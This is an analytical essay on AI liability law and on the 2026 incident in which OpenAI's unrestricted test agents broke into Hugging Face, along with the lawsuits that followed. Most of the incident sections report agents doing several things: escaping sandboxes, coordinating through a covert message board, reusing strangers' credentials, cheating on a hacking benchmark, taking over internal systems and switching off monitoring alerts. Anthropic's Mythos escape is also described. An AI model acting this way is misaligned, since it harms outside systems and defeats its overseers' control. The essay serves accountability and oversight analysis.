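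The best argument for lawsuits is that developers understand their models far better than any agency does. Weil argues that rules can only make companies adopt safety methods that already exist, while strict liability rewards them for inventing new ones. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can also discourage developers from learning about their risks, because a company that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence for future plaintiffs and exposed itself to punitive damages. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation is generally sufficient alone and that society usually does best with both. Rules can set a minimum level of care, and the threat of a lawsuit can encourage companies to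 go beyond it when they know of a danger the rules don't cover.

### California's argument about waiting for harm

This question became a political dispute in 2024, after the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Under the version before the legislature that summer, the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules even if nobody had been harmed.

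Anthropic objected to this in a letter to lawmakers in July. According to Weil, the company wanted the state to drop pre-harm enforcement and rely on deterrence, by making developers answer for "actual catastrophes". Companies would choose their own precautions, but a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for officials to write detailed rules, because researchers were still working out what best practice was.

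Weil shares Anthropic's dislike of detailed rules, though he thinks the letter misdescribed parts of the bill. But he gives two reasons why Anthropic's alternative would not work. If nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, a developer could follow best practice, cause harm anyway and owe nothing. And no court could hold a company responsible for human extinction. Weil thinks Anthropic should support punitive damages for near misses, because its chief executive signed a public statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk from AI.

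Wiener amended the bill in August, and the changes gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. The state could now seek financial penalties only if a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop doing something dangerous. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

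Whether developers were liable for risks or only for results under the amended bill would have depended on the exception for imminent threats. A 2 per cent chance of a fatal attack at some point after a release is a serious danger, but it would be hard to call imminent. If a court agreed that it was not imminent, California could have fined B but would have had to leave A alone, although both had made the same decision. Anthropic's worry about premature rules was reasonable, and Shavell's analysis gives it some support, but it is a reason to write flexible rules or to let experts interpret them. A regulator that waits for the catastrophe learns what best practice was too late to use it.

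### What the current laws punish

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes, and she signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now relies on published safety plans and incident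 reports, as California's does, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it uses the same revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistle-blower protections that earlier drafts contained.

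The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk as well as write about it. The European Commission can demand access to a model, order safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that break these rules deliberately or negligently.

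| | What leads to a penalty | Must harm come first? | Must developers report near misses? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 as amended (vetoed) | Breaking the safety rules | Yes, unless the threat is imminent | Yes, if an incident clearly raised the risk of critical harm | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, failing to publish or report, or making false statements | No | Rarely | $1 million per violation |
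| New York's RAISE Act as amended | Failing to report, or making false statements | No | Some safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess or reduce systemic risk, to report serious incidents, or to obey the Commission | No | Not generally, since a "serious incident" is one that has led to harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

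All three enacted laws therefore allow a penalty before anyone gets hurt, which Anthropic had asked California not to allow. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the New York attorney general's power to sue over missing reports and false statements, neither of which has to have harmed anyone. But the American laws mostly punish developers for hiding a risk or breaking a promise about it, much as prosecutors punished FirstEnergy for misleading its regulator.

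Suppose C published a framework that allowed it to release dangerous models to keep up with its rivals, followed that framework when it released its model, and truthfully reported a 40 per cent chance of disaster. SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk a developer may take, so California would have little basis for fining C under that law. The Commission could say that C had failed to reduce a systemic risk and order it to withdraw the model. Of the three laws, only the European one lets a regulator directly judge whether a developer took too large a risk.

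None of them deals well with A's near miss at the hospital. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Ramakrishnan notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. But people were directing this attack, and no catastrophe followed, so A probably wouldn't have to report it. SB 1047 would have been more useful, because it defined reportable incidents by the danger they revealed.

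The American laws may have more effect through the records they create than through their fines. Jurors can see from a dated framework what precautions the developer thought necessary before anyone knew the outcome, and a plaintiff could use a broken promise as evidence of negligence. The fines are tiny. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company is $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. If the safe course were to delay a release at a cost of $500 million, a company that thought only about money would ignore the American fine, and would wait to avoid the European maximum only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 83 per cent.

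## What followed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The damage was limited, but four months later California sued OpenAI for endangering the public. The risks that developers A, B and C took were assumed for the example, but people have to judge OpenAI's risk-taking from the company's records, most of which it wrote itself.

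### The test and the warnings

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI explained in its August technical report that it had turned off the filters that stop its public models from pursuing dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that its public products have.

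The test was very hard. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' computers.

OpenAI had evidence well before the break-in that its sandboxes were leaking.

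| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got onto the internet without permission, with help from messages they left one another on a shared internal service | An internal team noticed at about this time, but the work continued |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
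| 5 July | Had taken control of the shared service, which crashed | Staff took it offline and closed the gaps they had found. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led staff to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

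Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's own report, its monitoring raised the alarm and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, the alarm came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

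The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords to its systems, and copied four private collections of code and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an account at another service and an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's customers lost no data. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the required answer by cheating, and carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found, which OpenAI's version did not do.

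### In what sense was it a near miss?

An intruder got into Hugging Face's servers and took private data, so for Hugging Face the incident was not a near miss. It can be called a near miss only in relation to some greater harm, and commentators have had several in mind.

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The agents were capable of breaking into well-defended computers. But they chose Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold the answers to their test, which a hospital would not have had. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Patients were probably not in much danger from this attack.

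Wider damage through Hugging Face itself was much closer to happening. More than 18 million developers use its platform, and the agents had administrator-level control of part of it. Someone with the same access who wanted to do harm might have been able to reach many of those developers. The agents would have needed a different aim to do this, but they were already in the right system and perhaps already had the skill.

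Human extinction was much further from happening, since many more things would have had to go wrong. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which suits it better than "near miss". People can learn a lot from a break-in about how badly a developer contains its agents, even if a catastrophe was never close.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation after the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

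The suit makes two claims under laws much older and broader than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The main allegations involve danger, harm and deception.

| What California alleges | What it concerns |
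|---|---|
| OpenAI removed safeguards from dangerous models and failed to contain or watch them | Danger |
| It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | Mostly danger, since the figure does not show how many cases did damage |
| Its agents broke into Hugging Face and got into other organisations' systems, including Australian government websites | Harm |
| It assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight | Deception |
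| It broke its own internal safety policies | Danger, and deception if it had told people it followed them |
| It gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages | Lack of openness |

The nuisance claim comes closest to judging OpenAI by risk. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state thinks careless tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society. A judge who took up that argument would have to weigh a risk against its benefits, much as a criminal court does when deciding whether a risk was justifiable. The harm to Hugging Face would be evidence of the danger, but the claim extends to everyone with a computer on the internet.

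The deception claim should be easier to decide because a judge can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without estimating the probability of a disaster. For the same reason, prosecutors found it easier to punish FirstEnergy for misleading its regulator than for running a corroded reactor. But winning on deception alone would not establish that the testing was too dangerous.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control as violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in in under eleven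 minutes. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. Profits are hard to identify because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money, because it could change how the company runs its next test.

The state has a reason to ask for such an order now. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If that danger continues, a fine for what happened in July would do little to reduce it.

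### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour and would continue to work with Bonta's office. But Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

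No court has yet assessed either account. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no reply from the company in court and no ruling.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some of its most advanced training, and promised stricter isolation, less internet access and closer monitoring of what its agents write as they reason. CyberScoop reports that staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. Under that rule, the test that set off the alert on 27 June might have stopped automatically unless someone had found a good reason to let it run.

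These repairs do not show that OpenAI was careless before July, because careful companies also learn from accidents. But OpenAI found that running its unreleased models with the instructions and software that public ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI therefore already had a very effective safeguard and had left it out of the test. Whether its reason for doing so was good enough is central to the dispute about fault.

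### Was anyone negligent?

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable for the damage, however carefully it had hired and trained him. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not cover AI agents because they are neither employees nor legal persons. The main federal hacking law applies to those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. To win damages, Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent.

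Weil doubts that it could. Its best argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards. But there are good reasons to find out what an unrestrained model can do, and OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and put them in an isolated environment. A court would also have to decide what reasonable care means when developers cannot verify that a model has the aims they intended and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Weil thinks the precautions failed even though they were not obviously careless, and he takes this as support for his proposals of strict liability and punitive damages.

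He wrote within days of OpenAI's first announcement, about a month before the company published its account of the earlier warnings. That account makes negligence much easier to argue. A court can ask whether a careful company would have restarted the tests on 7 July, and it doesn't need a theory of how to train a trustworthy model to do so. Two days earlier, staff had found that agents had taken over one of the few services they could reach. Waiting would have delayed some research but given staff time to learn what the agents had been doing since May.

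The reason for relaxing the safeguards also does not excuse the lack of supervision. Testers have to let an agent try things to find out what it can do, but they can still watch it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI concluded in its own report that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the agents' conduct as unsafe. The company could presumably have used those guardrails to alert staff without blocking the agents, and the test would still have measured what the agents could do.

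OpenAI's best defence is that, by the company's account, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen some of the activity in May. If so, they were probably not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The defence is weaker against a charge of negligence, because a company that tests agents for their ability to hack should make sure that news of an escape reaches the people responsible for containing them.

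OpenAI already held records that help show how foreseeable the break-in was. On 13 May, an agent looked for a file using a stranger's Hugging Face access key that had been exposed online. On 26 May, agents in a separate experiment found six more keys and used them to set up a page on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between the second episode and the July attack, but both May episodes showed that its agents would use other people's credentials. If staff had seen these records by 7 July, California's phrase "entirely foreseeable" seems fair. If nobody had looked at them, the phrase is too strong for what staff knew, though they arguably should have looked.

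All these signals are clearer in hindsight. The on-call staff on 27 June saw one alert among what may have been many, and their advice to continue may have been an honest mistake. The restart in July is harder to defend as one, because by then the company had found the agents in control of its own system.

### "Rogue" agents

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue" or "autonomous", because these words make the attack sound like a machine's decision. They describe the incident instead as 64 days of ordinary management failures, from 26 May, when a team noticed the escape, to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running. They say the company did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after it had confirmed the models' part in the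 attack.

They are right that the agents' behaviour does not settle who was at fault. People can still ask why OpenAI didn't control the agents or, if it couldn't, why it ran them on a network with a route to the internet. Both questions are about a decision that somebody at OpenAI made. The complaint takes the same view and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies".

But Nguyen and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe the first warning as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden". Those words suggest that someone understood the danger and carried on, which would be close to recklessness. OpenAI's version, in which different teams each knew part of what was happening, would be closer to negligence. Nguyen and colleagues' timeline also lists the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, and their 70,000 messages and files, under 27 June. That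 makes the decision not to stop the test look much worse, but the figure for the agents is from July.

The corrected date comes from the only independent investigation inside OpenAI, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at the company. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, dates the 1,200 agents to 7–13 July. The investigators studied the agents' reasoning in detail but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI investigated it properly. Nearly everything known about the managers' reasoning comes from OpenAI.

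The agents' behaviour is useful evidence of how dangerous the next test might be, though it is weak evidence about fault. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. Investigators could miss that if they studied only the managers, and might never ask who was supposed to check the training if they studied only the agents.

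### The other inquiries

California is one of several authorities looking into the incident. Nguyen and colleagues also list a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and separate efforts by Alabama, Montana and Florida. City & State PA reported in *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Pennsylvania joined a group of 15 states in August demanding more openness from OpenAI. The states think OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those laws mostly protect people from deception and the loss of their data, so they address the harm that occurred better than the risk of worse harm.

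Private groups have sued too. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes a case that a public interest law group filed on 29 September to hold OpenAI liable for the attack. In November, a few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a much broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, published by the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports that the nonprofits want a halt to further AI development on the grounds that the companies cannot adequately control what they build. Their case is about risk, and it treats OpenAI much like companies that had no part in the attack.

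### Did other developers do the same thing?

Pusateri's reply to the lawsuit raises a fair question. If other developers took similar risks, California may be punishing OpenAI for its bad luck.

Anthropic had a comparable lapse a few months earlier. In April it disclosed that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained access it was not supposed to have. Like OpenAI, Anthropic learned of the escape only after it had happened. Booth reports that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. According to Anthropic's system card, the model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Booth mentions no victim outside the company, whereas in OpenAI's case Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police.

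The day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal model after realising the model had escaped its sandbox. An employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Someone judging OpenAI by the risks it took would want to examine these cases as closely as the attack, since the agents may have escaped for similar reasons and found less to break into.

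Google and Meta are harder to compare. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, presumably including these two. But an industry-wide total cannot show whether one company's agents were better contained, less capable or just less closely watched.

The same problem affects the figure of more than 80 that California uses against OpenAI. It refers to cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control during testing. Nobody has confirmed that each involved an attack, and some may have been minor, but Bonta's description of the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes it sound as if there had been 80 attacks. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how hard it looked for escapes. Suppose one company runs a million tests, detects 80 per cent of its agents' escapes and reports 80, while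 another runs 100,000, detects 10 per cent and reports five. The first had 100 escapes, or one in 10,000 tests. The second had 50, or one in 2,000, so its agents escaped five times as often although it reported far fewer cases.

### Why did OpenAI get the lawsuit?

There is some evidence that OpenAI's conduct was worse than a single unlucky lapse, since it had several warnings and restarted its tests after the most serious one. Anthropic deserves less blame for the Mythos incident if it had no similar warnings before the email in the park, but if it had them and carried on, the two companies may have behaved much alike. Readers can't tell which is true unless the public accounts of the incident include any earlier alerts at Anthropic and what staff did about them.

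The result also mattered. California opened its investigation after Hugging Face had been attacked, although OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. If the agents had found no usable passwords on 10 July and had got no further, the decision to restart on 7 July would have been just as careful or careless. But no victim would have announced a break-in, and Bonta might never have heard about the restart.

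OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and its investigators had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But Booth notes that no law compelled OpenAI to come forward, because the reporting rules in California and New York cover only incidents that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says the version the legislature first passed would have required a report. After coming forward, OpenAI published the dates of its own missed warnings and gave Bonta the figure of more than 80. Much of the case against the company therefore comes from its own disclosures, and a rival could conclude that it is safer to write less down.

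Publicity probably helped too, since hundreds of agents attacking a well-known company attract more attention than an email received in a park. Bonta had also approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays this from Politico. He might therefore have had grounds to examine OpenAI first even if every developer had been equally careless.

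These explanations overlap too much for anyone to say how much each contributed. The attack brought publicity and led OpenAI to publish the report that revealed its earlier warnings. Nobody has asked Anthropic, Google and Meta the same questions and published the answers side by side. METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Its proposal focuses on why the agents misbehaved, but to compare developers fairly, investigators would also need each company's alerts, the number of tests it ran, and the reasons its managers gave for continuing, including in cases where the agents escaped but did no damage.
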